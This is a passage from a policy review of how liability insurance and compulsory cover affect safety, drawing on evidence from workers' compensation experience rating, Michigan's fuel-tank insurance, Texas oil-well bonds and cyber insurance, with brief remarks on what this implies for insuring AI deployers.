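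When liability doesn't depend on fault, insurers also have less room to save money through legal defence instead of safety. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) recommends no-fault liability for AI catastrophes partly for this reason. Under workers' compensation, however, employers and insurers can still dispute whether an injury happened at work or how long the worker needs to stay at home.

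### The same injury rate in a large firm and a small one

The premium starts as a rate for the industry multiplied by the employer's payroll. The insurer then multiplies the result by an experience modification factor, which compares the employer's past injury costs with those expected of an employer of its size and industry. In simplified form:

modification factor = 1 + Z × (own injury costs ÷ expected injury costs − 1)

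Z, the credibility of the employer's record, rises with the size of the firm. Suppose a large manufacturer and a small one each have 1.5 serious injuries a year per 100 workers, in an industry where the average is 1, and each injury costs $40,000. The table leaves out the insurer's expenses and uses assumed Z values of 0.9 for the large firm and 0.1 for the small one.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
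|---|---|---|
| Workers | 2,000 | 20 |
| Expected injury costs per year | $800,000 | $8,000 |
| Own average injury costs per year | $1,200,000 | $12,000 |
| Modification factor | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| Premium | $1,160,000 | $8,400 |
| Injury costs prevented by matching the industry average | $400,000 | $4,000 |
| Premium saved by matching the industry average | $360,000 | $400 |

The large firm keeps 90% of what it saves by preventing injuries, and the small firm keeps 10%. The insurer has a good reason to treat them differently, because luck plays a much larger part in a small firm's record.

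The discount also comes late. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?*, explain that California's factor uses three years of claims, ending a year before the policy starts. A firm that becomes safer this year gets its first discount in two years and the full discount in four.

Actual formulas usually give the first few thousand dollars of a claim more weight than the rest, because the number of injuries is more informative to an insurer than the cost of one bad injury. This can make a small firm's premium rise disproportionately after minor claims. In an example from *Experience Rating Workers' Compensation Insurance* (Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury, 2012), a single $3,700 claim adds $12,000 to a small Californian employer's premiums over three years. That employer would save money by paying the doctor itself and not reporting the injury.

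Insurers adjust premiums very little for an employer's injury record unless the law requires it. California exempts employers with premiums below roughly $8,000 a year from its compulsory rating formula. Neuhauser and colleagues found that a $10,000 claim raised an exempt employer's price by about 0.5%, whereas the formula would have raised it by about 16%. Competition had evidently not led insurers to reward small firms for a good record, and there is little reason to expect it to do so for small AI deployers.

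### Do rated employers have fewer injuries?

The best-known estimate, from Moore and Viscusi's *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (1989), is that deaths at work would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. They combined a 1982 household survey with new federal records of workplace deaths to examine how death rates varied with the benefits available to injured workers. Higher benefits could in principle make workers less careful, but employers' response to higher premiums appears to have outweighed any such effect.

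The 20% figure is an extrapolation, because every state had workers' compensation by then. Like the malpractice studies, it measures the effect of making employers pay, not the effect of insuring them.

Another way to test experience rating is to see what happens when benefits rise. Workers then lose less by reporting an injury or staying at home, so recorded injuries tend to go up. But an employer whose premium follows its own record also pays more for each injury, which gives it a reason to prevent injuries that an employer with a flat premium lacks. Ruser (1985), in *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, predicted that higher benefits would therefore raise injury rates less in large firms, whose premiums follow their own records more closely, and tested this with data on 25 manufacturing industries. Ruser (1991), in *Workers' Compensation and Occupational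 Injuries and Illnesses*, followed individual workplaces from 1979 to 1984. Higher benefits generally increased the number of injuries that led to lost working days, but the increase was smaller in larger workplaces. Experience rating may not be the whole explanation, because large employers differ from small ones in other ways, such as having safety departments.

California's exemption allows a closer comparison between small employers just above and just below the size threshold. Neuhauser and colleagues used about 380,000 records and preliminarily estimated that rating reduced injuries and costs by 8–16%. WorkCompCentral gives the later figure as a 6–9% reduction in losses. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the bureau that calculates the factors, made a similar comparison with 7,953 employers. Claims fell by 17% more among newly rated employers in the first year, but the estimate was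 too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Zhang and colleagues got a clearer result from employers whose factor rose from below average to above average, by a mean of 34 percentage points. Compared with other rated employers, these firms cut their claims by an extra 3% in the first year and 8% by the third. Claims tend to fall after an unusually bad year whatever a firm does, so they used the following year, which doesn't count towards the new factor, as the baseline. This removes most of the problem, though if a rush of inexperienced recruits caused the injuries, the effect could take longer than a year to wear off.

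A rule change at one regional office of France's public insurer created a natural experiment. Until 2007, the North Picardy office charged employers for few of their workers' musculoskeletal disorders, such as back and wrist strain (441 of 1,536 cases in 2004). When it began to apply the national rule, the number of cases charged to the average workplace nearly quadrupled. Employers found out in the second half of 2008, when they received a list of the cases and their costs.

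*Experience Rating, Incidence of Musculoskeletal Disorders and Related Absences* (Lengagne and Afrite, 2015) compared 14,623 workplaces in North Picardy with about 33,000 in four other regions. Between 2008 and 2009, cases of musculoskeletal disorders fell by 15% and days of absence by 14%, relative to the other regions. New and very small workplaces, which had never benefited from the old practice, showed no such fall. But absences in North Picardy had grown unusually fast the year before, so part of the drop may have been a return to normal. The 15% fall is also fairly modest given how much more employers had to pay for.

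*Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (Tompa, Trevithick and colleagues, 2007) found moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries, mostly from studies with crude measures, and strong evidence that safety regulators' citations and fines reduce them. The newer studies strengthen the case for experience rating, but they mostly estimate reductions below 20%, and nearly all of them rely on claims data.

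### Injuries that never become claims

An employer can reduce its claims without making anyone safer. It can contest claims, avoid hiring people who seem likely to get hurt, or threaten a worker who wants to report an injury. It can also keep paying an injured worker's wages so that the insurer doesn't learn of the lost time. The Institute for Work & Health's *Suppression of workplace injury and illness claims* (2014) defines claim suppression as any employer action that hinders proper reporting of a work injury.

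Ontario, which set employers' rebates and surcharges based on their workers' claims, has looked for claim suppression more thoroughly than most places. At public hearings in 2011, the law professor Harry Arthurs heard some 50 accounts of employers who had mistreated injured workers to avoid a surcharge or collect a rebate. Only one account was independently confirmed. Consultants later examined 100 files in which the authorities had charged an employer with an offence. In 48 of them the employer had tried to stop a worker from claiming, in nine cases with open threats. Suppression clearly happened, but files on employers already facing charges can't show how common it was.

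The institute's *Over a third of work-related ER visits in Ontario don't show up* (2022) describes a study of 1.9 million emergency visits between 2004 and 2017 that hospital staff had attributed to work. About 36% had no matching compensation claim. Much of this gap can be explained without employers suppressing claims. About a quarter of Ontario's workers were outside the compensation system, and if they were injured as often as everyone else, they would account for 25 of the 36 percentage points. Other workers don't know that they can claim or don't think it worth the trouble. The institute's *Nature and extent of claim suppression in B.C.'s workers' compensation system* (2021) found that these were the most common reasons for not claiming in British Columbia.

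Ontario made its premiums more sensitive to claims in 2004. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) followed 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. Several kinds of claims fell after the change, but they had already been falling, and the uneven pattern suggested that firms might be focusing on managing claims and costs. If firms had suppressed many more claims, the share of emergency visits with a matching claim should have dropped, but it was around two thirds in 2004 and 69% in 2007–08, so the hospital data show no sign of a surge in suppression. The share did fall to 59% by 2011, which the researchers suspect happened because temporary and gig work had become more common among the young.

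Researchers who have only claims data try to tell prevention from suppression by looking at which claims disappear. A cut finger is easier to hide than a broken leg, so if employers are suppressing claims, mostly cheap ones should disappear and the average cost of the rest should rise. Neuhauser and colleagues found no change in the average cost and concluded that rating had made workplaces safer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, claims involving time off work had fallen by 11% by the third year, compared with 8% for all claims, which also seems to point to prevention.

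These tests can miss suppression that hides the lost time but not the claim. If an employer keeps paying a worker who is off for three weeks with a back injury, the records may show only a claim for a doctor's visit. Lost-time claims then fall faster than total claims, just as they would if the employer had prevented serious injuries, and the average cost needn't rise. In Manitoba, reviewers judged that 11% of the accepted claims they examined with no recorded lost time had probably involved time off.

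Deaths are much harder to hide, so Moore and Viscusi's result is valuable despite its age. Together, the studies suggest that rated employers prevent some injuries, but the fall in claims probably overstates how many. An AI deployer whose premiums depended on its reported incidents would also be tempted to conceal them. Concealment might be easier for the deployer, because injured workers know they are hurt, while someone wrongly refused a loan may never learn that an AI agent made the mistake.

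### Did insurers' inspectors halve the injury rate?

Insurers can also inspect workplaces for hazards. Trout credits their inspectors and safety engineers with helping to cut American injury rates by 50% between 1926 and 1945, after compensation laws had made employers responsible for injuries. Aldrich's figures don't show a general decline that large. Manufacturing had 24.2 injuries per million hours worked in 1926, 14.9 in 1939 and 18.6 in 1945, so its rate fell by 38% before the war but by only 23% over the whole period. In coal mining, the rate fell by 32% between 1931 and 1945. Some industries did better, and the rate in steel fell by almost three quarters between 1910–13 and 1937–39.

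Much of the decline had other causes. Aldrich notes that workers changed jobs less often, so fewer of them were new and inexperienced. Electric motors replaced dangerous systems for carrying power through the factory, and electric light made hazards easier to see. Injuries also tend to rise in booms, when factories run at full capacity, so the Depression probably lowered the injury figures for the 1930s, just as wartime production raised those for 1945.

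Compensation laws still seem to have mattered, because they made injuries expensive. Large companies set up safety departments, put guards on machines and founded the National Safety Council in 1913 to share information. Railways came under a liability law instead. It raised the cost of a worker's death from perhaps $200 to $2,000, and death rates among railway workers fell steadily after 1910. Employers could evidently respond to higher costs without a compensation insurer to guide them.

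Insurers did contribute expertise. According to a history of safety science from TU Delft, Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at Travelers Insurance, urged companies to manage safety systematically. He calculated that an accident's indirect costs, such as stopped production, were four times the compensation paid. His figures, which later researchers have questioned, gave factory managers a reason to care about losses that insurance didn't cover.

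Small firms reduced injuries less than large ones did, which suggests that inspectors were not the main cause of the improvement. If they had been, small firms should have benefited most, since few could afford their own safety engineers. Aldrich attributes the difference to small firms' premiums, which were essentially the same whatever their accident rate.

Practical help from an insurer can probably still make a large difference at a particular workplace. Ohio's state-run insurer paid part of the cost of safety equipment for 468 employers between 2003 and 2009. Among the workers affected, claims fell by 66% after allowing for general trends. Some of these employers had probably applied after a bad run of injuries, so part of the fall would have happened anyway.

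### From the premium to the supervisor

The employer pays the premium, but a supervisor decides whether to stop the line while someone clears a jam. In a small firm the supervisor is often the owner, who notices every increase, but the premium barely depends on the firm's record. A large firm's premium depends heavily on its record, but the bill goes to head office, far from the people who run the line. This may help explain why medium-sized employers responded most in California. After their factor rose above average, their claims fell by an extra 8% over the next three years, compared with 5% for large employers and 2% for small ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest other reasons. Small firms have less money to spend on safety, and many large ones have big deductibles, so the factor matters less to them.

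A large company can pass the incentive on to its managers by charging each plant for its own injuries or by making safety part of a manager's appraisal. It also has to avoid paying people to take risks. Aldrich describes coal miners who were paid by the ton and often neglected safety when it slowed them down. If supervisors get a bonus for months without a claim, they can earn it by talking injured workers out of reporting. Rewarding supervisors for fixing known hazards gives them less reason to discourage reports.

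Customers can give an employer more reason to improve its injury record than the premium alone does. Some construction clients refuse bids from contractors whose modification factor is above a set limit, so a bad record can lose a contractor work as well as raise its premium. Zhang and colleagues examined three industries separately and found the largest response in construction, where firms whose factor rose above average cut their claims by an extra 15% by the third year. A site manager who might lose the next contract has a direct reason to prevent injuries. At a company that deploys an AI agent, the people who set the agent's permissions most need such a reason, but they may never see the insurance bill.

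## Fuel tanks and oil wells: compulsory cover for firms that could not pay

Many petrol stations could not afford to clean up a serious leak from their underground tanks, and many small oil companies could not afford to seal their old wells. If they went bankrupt, the state could be left with the bill. In theory, compulsory cover makes such judgment-proof firms more careful, provided its price reflects their risk. Two changes in American law tested this. In 1995 Michigan closed a public fund that had covered leaking tanks at a flat price, so owners had to turn to private insurers. From 2002 Texas required every oil and gas producer to put up financial security for its wells.

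### Michigan closes its tank fund

Before 1990 nearly all underground fuel tanks had a single wall of bare steel, which can rust through and leak fuel into drinking water. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules requiring tank owners to show they could pay for clean-up and for harm to others. Most petrol stations needed $1 million of cover per leak, but few could buy it at the time. *Availability of Insurance for Petroleum Underground Storage Tanks*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), reports that two insurers covered about 15% of the country's tanks and that at least six others had left the market.

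Many states therefore set up public funds that counted as the compulsory cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana did so in 1988 or 1989. An owner typically paid $100 per tank each year, and a fuel tax of about a cent a gallon supplied most of the money. The fee was the same for a new fibreglass tank as for a rusting steel one. The funds could refuse to pay owners who broke the technical rules, but administrators rarely wanted to, because a refusal could leave the site polluted.

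By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax by 0.8 cents a gallon and kept its fund. Michigan stopped accepting new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private cover.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared what happened next in Michigan with what happened in Illinois and Indiana, which both kept their funds. They used state records of about 236,000 tanks and every reported leak from 1990 to 2003. The rates below cover all sites with a working tank at any time after 1986, including those that later closed.

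| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, largely because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Michigan had about 26,000 sites, so this comes to roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At an average clean-up cost of $125,000, the saving is about $400 million.

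These totals assume that Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. Michigan started from a higher rate, so one could equally assume the same percentage fall. On that assumption, its rate would have fallen to 3.51 without the switch, and private insurance would still have prevented about 2,000 leaks, worth $250 million.

### What the insurers priced

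Private insurers set premiums mainly by a tank's age, material, number of walls, size and contents, and by any earlier leaks at the site. In 1997, three insurers quoted between $825 and $1,350 a year for a new fibreglass system with three tanks. For an unprotected steel system from 1975, one quoted $3,800, another $5,610, and the third refused to cover it. In 2004, the insurer Zurich charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and ten times as much for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak added 10–20% to the premium.

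Differences of this size could change an owner's decision. Suppose a station has three single-walled tanks that are 25 years old. Yin and colleagues calculate from Zurich's prices that replacing them now instead of in a year would save $3,300 in premiums. Bringing the $100,000 project forward by a year would cost about $2,700, mostly in interest, so the owner would save money by replacing them now. On the same assumptions, early replacement pays off for any single-walled system that is at least 20 years old. Under a flat fee, replacing a system early would not lower the owner's premiums, whatever its age.

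The premiums also favoured better replacement tanks. A double-walled tank cost $2,600–3,000 more than a basic one, but it reduced premiums by more than $5,300 in present value over 30 years.

The higher cost of private cover did not drive more stations out of business in Michigan than in Illinois. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites still operating fell from 90% to 34% in Michigan and from 88% to 31% in Illinois. However, the sites that closed in Michigan had leaked more often while they were open, at 18 leaks a year per 100 sites compared with 10 in Illinois. Michigan's closures were also spread over the late 1990s, while many in Illinois came in 1999, once the federal deadline had passed.

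The leak rate also fell at stations that stayed open throughout, by 4.57 per 100 in Michigan and 2.55 in Illinois. Michigan's stations cut their number of tanks by 16%. The number of tanks over 20 years old at each station stayed level in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. Yin and colleagues attribute about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois to these surviving stations and half to the closure of leak-prone ones. Owners clearly got rid of old tanks, but Yin and colleagues had no records of maintenance or rust protection, so they could not tell whether owners also took better care of the remaining ones.

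### Checking the Michigan result

Careful owners are unlikely to have chosen different kinds of cover from careless ones. The public funds were so cheap that practically every owner used them where they existed, and every owner had to leave Michigan's fund when it closed. Officials told Yin and colleagues that nearly all owners had the required cover.

Under-reporting is a more serious possibility, as it was for workplace injuries, because a privately insured owner who reports a leak faces a higher premium and usually a deductible of $5,000 or $10,000. But hiding a leak was risky. The fine was $11,000 a day, inspectors visited 30–40% of sites each year in Michigan and Illinois, and an insurer could cancel the cover of an owner who had concealed a leak. Concealment would mostly delay discovery, because the fuel stays in the ground, owners had to have the ground checked when they removed a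 tank, and buyers would normally test the soil. Yin and colleagues had no direct data on hidden leaks, but EPA officials told them the agency had no evidence that privately insured owners reported less.

The timing of reports may have distorted the result more. In 1992 Michigan's fund told owners that it would stop taking claims in 90 days, but it stayed open, according to the Michigan Underground Storage Tank System Cleanup Advisory Board (2013). In 1994 the legislature decided to close it, and the last claims were due in June 1995. Each deadline gave owners a reason to look for leaks while the state would still pay. Leaks found early would raise Michigan's rate before the switch and lower it afterwards, even if no tank became safer. Yin and colleagues leave 1995 out of their averages, which removes the final rush of reports but not the later drop that would occur because fewer leaks were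 left to find.

Michigan also changed its clean-up law in 1995, including the rules on who was liable and how clean a site had to be. Neither this change nor the deadlines would obviously explain why stations in Michigan stopped accumulating old tanks while those in Illinois did not. So private insurance probably prevented leaks, but because only one state made the switch, the 20% figure is less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Nine more states closed their funds to new claims between 1996 and 2007, and Yin and colleagues recommend repeating the test in those states.

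Station owners in Michigan had cover both before and after 1995. The study therefore compares risk-priced insurance with flat-priced cover, and it cannot show whether stations leaked less with insurance than they would have without it.

### Private cover left gaps

The selectiveness that gives owners an incentive can also leave no one to pay for a leak. EPA (2011) examined 25 tank policies from 12 insurers. Every policy provided at least $1 million per leak, and federal rules kept the insurer liable even if the owner went bankrupt. The insurer also had to pay the deductible and recover it from the owner afterwards, so that a dispute over a few thousand dollars wouldn't delay the clean-up.

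However, these policies covered a leak only if it began after a date stated in the policy and the owner claimed in time. An owner who suspects an older leak has little reason to look for it. Three of the insurers ended cover for new leaks from a tank once the owner stopped using it, although federal rules still required cover until the tank was permanently closed. The owner of a struggling station with idle tanks is the kind of owner that compulsory cover is meant for. EPA describes insurance as "a financing mechanism, not a financial guarantee".

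Some states pay for what the policies leave out. An Arizona programme helps owners pay clean-up costs that their cover doesn't meet, according to a presentation published by NEIWPCC (2025), an interstate body for water pollution control. In Michigan, the advisory board concluded in 2013 that private insurance was not the best way to protect the public from leaks, and recommended a new public fund. Most of its members came from the fuel business, which would benefit from subsidised cover, but their complaint that private insurance was unreliable fits what EPA found. A public fund with risk-based fees might provide reliable cover without the subsidy, though Yin and colleagues knew of no state fund that charged owners more even after a leak.

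### Texas requires every producer to post a bond

Texas had thousands of very small oil and gas producers. Of the roughly 8,200 active between 1996 and 2002, a fifth earned less than $27,000 a year. When a well is no longer useful, its operator has to plug it with cement, or gas and salty water can leak into the groundwater. Plugging brings in no money, so a firm that is about to close has a financial incentive not to do it. If the firm then disappears or goes bankrupt, the well becomes an orphan, and the state may eventually have to plug it.

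A law passed in June 2001 required all producers to back up their obligations with a bond, a letter of credit from a bank or a cash deposit. Under the Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* section, a firm with ten or fewer wells can meet the requirement with $25,000. A bond differs somewhat from liability insurance because the company that issues it (the surety) pays the state if the producer fails to do its duty, but can then demand the money back from the producer. A solvent producer therefore still bears the cost of its neglect, so there is little moral hazard. The surety loses money when the producer can't repay, so it needs to know which producers are likely to fail. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that premiums depended on a firm's ability to cover environmental costs and on its safety record.

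Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied how producers responded. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned each firm's renewal month long before, so firms couldn't choose to comply later. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had a bond with the output of firms that didn't need one yet, in the same month and at the same oil price.

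The table uses figures from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*. Years run from March to February, and the revenue bands are approximate.

| Producers by size | Annual revenue | Left the industry in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | Under $27,000 | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | $27,000–86,000 | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Third fifth | $86,000–251,000 | 8.2% | 13.5% |
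| Fourth fifth | $251,000–1.05 million | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | Over $1.05 million | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the share of firms leaving that year by 5–7 percentage points, after allowing for oil prices and trends. A comparison with producers in neighbouring Louisiana gives 7.5 points. The pattern by size makes sense because a sound firm pays a surety a fraction of the bond's face value each year, while a firm that no surety will back may have to deposit the full $25,000, about a year's revenue for many of the smallest firms.

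Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed produced about 5% less once they had a bond. Many leases, which are rights to produce oil or gas from a particular site, changed hands. The three groups of smallest firms transferred 15.6% of their leases that year, compared with 9.0% in the years before and after. They transferred 12.8% of their best leases, compared with 3.9%. Most of the production went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that the harm it caused may have exceeded its value. In this case, compulsory cover both reduced the level of activity and changed who carried it out.

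### More care, or fewer careless firms?

Environmental harm fell sharply. Departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. The number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65% overall and by 76% among the smallest 80% of firms. Violations of the rules on protecting water and plugging idle wells fell by 25% overall and by 33% among the smaller firms, while the largest firms' record hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the smaller firms had been relying on bankruptcy and the larger ones had not.

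Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69%, or by 51% relative to Louisiana. This is the weakest result. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to particular firms, so it isn't clear that small producers were responsible for the fall. The estimate also starts from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any firm had to comply. Some firms may have improved early to get a better price from a surety, but something else happening in Texas at the time could have caused the fall. Boomhower checked the state's other new oil and gas rules from 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

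According to the American Economic Association's summary, violations fell both because practices improved and because the firms with the worst records left. A rough calculation suggests that departures don't fully explain the drop. Among the smallest 80% of firms, about 18% left in 2002, compared with 10% the year before, so the rule pushed out perhaps 8%. If these firms ran 8% of the group's leases, they would have to have broken the rules about seven times as often as the firms that stayed for their departure alone to cut violations per lease by a third. A few probably did, but it is hard to believe that the whole group did, which suggests that many of the firms that stayed became more careful.

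The fall in orphan wells is harder to interpret. Some departing firms must have plugged wells they would otherwise have abandoned, but others sold their wells, and a sold well can still become an orphan later. Boomhower estimates the damage from an orphan well at about $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk to groundwater, so 13 fewer orphans a month would be worth about $19 million a year. The damage estimate rests on strong assumptions, and the total would be smaller if some of the sold wells later became orphans.

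Texas comes closer than Michigan to comparing cover with no cover. Producers had the same legal duty to plug their wells before and after the law, but the law made them arrange the money in advance, which a 1991 rule had already required of some firms. The result is good evidence that compulsory cover can make judgment-proof firms safer. But a surety can recover what it pays out from the producer, whereas a liability insurer normally can't recover more than the deductible from the firm it insures. Compulsory liability insurance would therefore weaken a solvent firm's incentive more than a bond does, and would depend more on accurate pricing to make up for it.

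### When the bond is too small

The Texas rule did not stop firms from leaving orphan wells. McFarland, an oil and gas lawyer, writes that the state last revised the amounts of security in 1991. Plugging a well now typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Even at $20,000 a well, a firm with ten wells would owe $200,000, and a $25,000 bond would pay an eighth of that. When Weatherly Oil and Gas went bankrupt in 2019, it abandoned several hundred Texas wells and left the state responsible for almost $10 million, as the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports.

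The federal government had let its bond requirements fall even further behind reclamation costs. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025), a campaign group, cites an official finding from 2019 that the average bond on federal land was $2,122 per well, while reclamation cost an average of $71,000. The minimum bond for a single lease had been $10,000 since 1960, until the government raised it to $150,000 in 2024.

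Low requirements also make it profitable to pass old wells to firms that can't afford to plug them. Using data from four states, including Texas, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are especially likely to be transferred and to end up with lower-revenue firms. After a transfer, wells produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. In 2002, by contrast, the new requirement moved production towards larger firms. An AI deployer could similarly run a risky agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory cover would prevent this only if the required amount depended on the harm the agent could do, not on the size of the company operating it.

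### Why these risks were easy to insure

Insurance for fuel tanks is unusually easy to price. Most leaks come from rust, so an insurer can judge much of the risk from a tank's age and material, which the owner can prove with an invoice. A study of several hundred sites in California, which Yin and colleagues cite, found that more than three quarters of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. Manufacturers also sold a well-known remedy, fibreglass and double-walled tanks with a 30-year warranty against corrosion. Owners had to report every leak, and hundreds of thousands of tanks were much alike, so insurers could learn how often each type failed without waiting for any one station to build up a record.

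Oil wells share most of these features. Plugging is a standard job, and an inspector can check whether a firm has done it. Texas kept records of each operator's wells, output and violations, so a surety could look up a producer's history before offering a bond. Thousands of producers did similar work, so the surety could also compare them.

An insurer covering AI deployers can check some safeguards just as easily, such as whether an agent needs a person's approval to send a payment, but it is much less likely to know how many losses that approval prevents. A developer can also replace the model behind an agent mid-policy, whereas a steel tank rusts at much the same rate each year.

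## Cyber insurance: why insurers struggled to reward good security

Insurers can judge much of a fuel tank's risk from its age and material, but a company's computer network is harder to assess because staff keep changing it and criminals keep looking for new ways in. Cyber insurance covers the cost of attacks on these networks. American officials once hoped it would encourage good security, much as private tank insurance seems to have encouraged better tanks in Michigan. A typical policy combines liability insurance, for suits by people whose data the attackers stole, with cover for the company's own losses, such as lost income and the cost of restoring its systems. Evidence about cyber insurance is therefore only partly evidence about liability insurance.

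### From stolen data to ransomware

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposed their personal information. People who learned of breaches began to sue, and insurers began to offer cover for the suits (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*). Legal costs were often the largest direct cost of a breach. In a 2015 survey cited in the paper, they averaged $1.07 million per company, compared with $170,000 for notifying the people affected.

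Insurers later extended the cover to other kinds of attack. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) dates the rapid growth of separate cyber policies to 2016. By 2020 at least four million American firms had cyber cover, twice as many as in 2016.

The US Department of Homeland Security had wanted this growth, and in October 2012 it gathered experts to discuss what was holding the market back. It hoped insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, offer discounts for them, and update their security requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. Ben-Shahar and Logue made the general case for this kind of private regulation the same year.

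For a long time, insurers had little financial pressure to reward good security. Lemnitzer's *Cyber Insurance After the Ransomware Explosion* describes cyber insurance as a small but enormously profitable business for two decades. Then ransomware attacks spread, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. Claims jumped unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, and some left the market.

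The insurers that stayed in the market became more selective. According to *Cybersecurity as a Service* (2024), each insurer set minimum security standards that a company had to meet before it could buy cover. A common requirement was multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. These standards were not necessarily based on claims data. An underwriter quoted in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) said that the company's overhaul of its ransomware model after the losses of 2020 came from the underwriter's own understanding and "not from real data".

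### Why better security earned so little

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers never learned to reward good cybersecurity, and that they will fail to reward AI safety for similar reasons. In cyber insurance, one problem was that insurers didn't know how common ransomware and espionage were or what they cost. Companies had to disclose thefts of personal data, but they could usually keep quiet about these other attacks, and most did so to protect their reputation and avoid lawsuits.

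Insurers gradually filled some of the gap with data from their own claims. But attackers change their methods when their targets improve their defences, so a safeguard that stopped most attacks last year may stop fewer this year.

An insurer could make up for poor records by examining each customer's network, but most send a questionnaire instead. A company may truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts, any one of which could let an attacker in. A technical inspection could find the gap, but it costs money and annoys the customer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and customers press for a light assessment, and that insurers comply for fear of losing business to competitors.

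Without a reliable measure of security, most insurers base the price on revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security gets little or nothing off its premium. Even when an insurer offers a discount, it may be too small to matter. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) gives the example of a company that would be unlikely to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit.

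Insurers could probably price more accurately than this. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) found that adding other facts about a company, even its customer reviews, improved predictions of cyber incidents based on revenue and industry alone. But a company can't make its network safer by collecting better reviews, so more accurate pricing doesn't necessarily reward the right precautions.

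Insurers refuse some applicants with poor security, so a company that needs cover has a strong reason to meet the insurer's minimum standard. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore go too far when they write that premiums stay the same whatever a company does. But an insurer that prices by revenue gives the company no reason to exceed that minimum. The effect on safety then depends on whether the insurer requires the right safeguards, and it can learn which ones are right only by finding out how attacks on its customers succeeded.

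### The reports that lawyers don't want

An insured company that discovers an attack usually calls its insurer's hotline, where a law firm typically answers. The lawyers recommend investigators from the insurer's approved list and often hire them on the company's behalf. Having a lawyer direct the investigation is meant to improve the company's chance of keeping the findings confidential. People suing the company can normally demand its documents, but American law protects some communications between a lawyer and a consultant who helps the lawyer give advice.

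In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a breach, and many lawyers concluded that it was safer to have no report. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied the effects of the ruling through 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others, which are also the basis of *Lessons Lost*. About half of the 23 lawyers they asked said they normally told investigators not to write a final report. One estimated that the share of cases with a written report had fallen from 75% before the ruling to at most 25%.

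Lawyers are especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator advises a company to replace an old server and the company delays, victims of a later breach can use the advice as evidence of negligence. Many lawyers therefore prefer investigators to give such advice orally. Some investigators objected that a company's security staff need a written report to persuade managers to fund repairs.

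Insurers learn very little from these investigations. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims, according to Woods and colleagues. Lawyers usually brief insurers by phone, and one broker described lawyers who showed slides but wouldn't let anyone photograph them. Insurers mostly accept this because they would have to pay the damages if a report helped victims win a lawsuit. Some also fear losing customers if they insist on seeing the reports.

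This is a clear case of the failure that worries Trout most, in which an insurer reduces liability without reducing harm. The insurer gets the whole benefit of winning the current lawsuit. Knowing how the attackers got in would help prevent future attacks, but competitors would get part of that benefit.

Liability insurers' records can also have the opposite effect, as they did in anaesthesia, where researchers used closed malpractice claims to find out why patients had died. In those cases the patients or their families had already sued. A cyber investigation usually begins before anyone sues, so a frank report can encourage a lawsuit or help the plaintiff win it. But Woods and colleagues point out that few cyber incidents lead to litigation. Insurers could therefore learn a good deal, at little legal risk, by asking for written findings on the attacks least likely to end in court.

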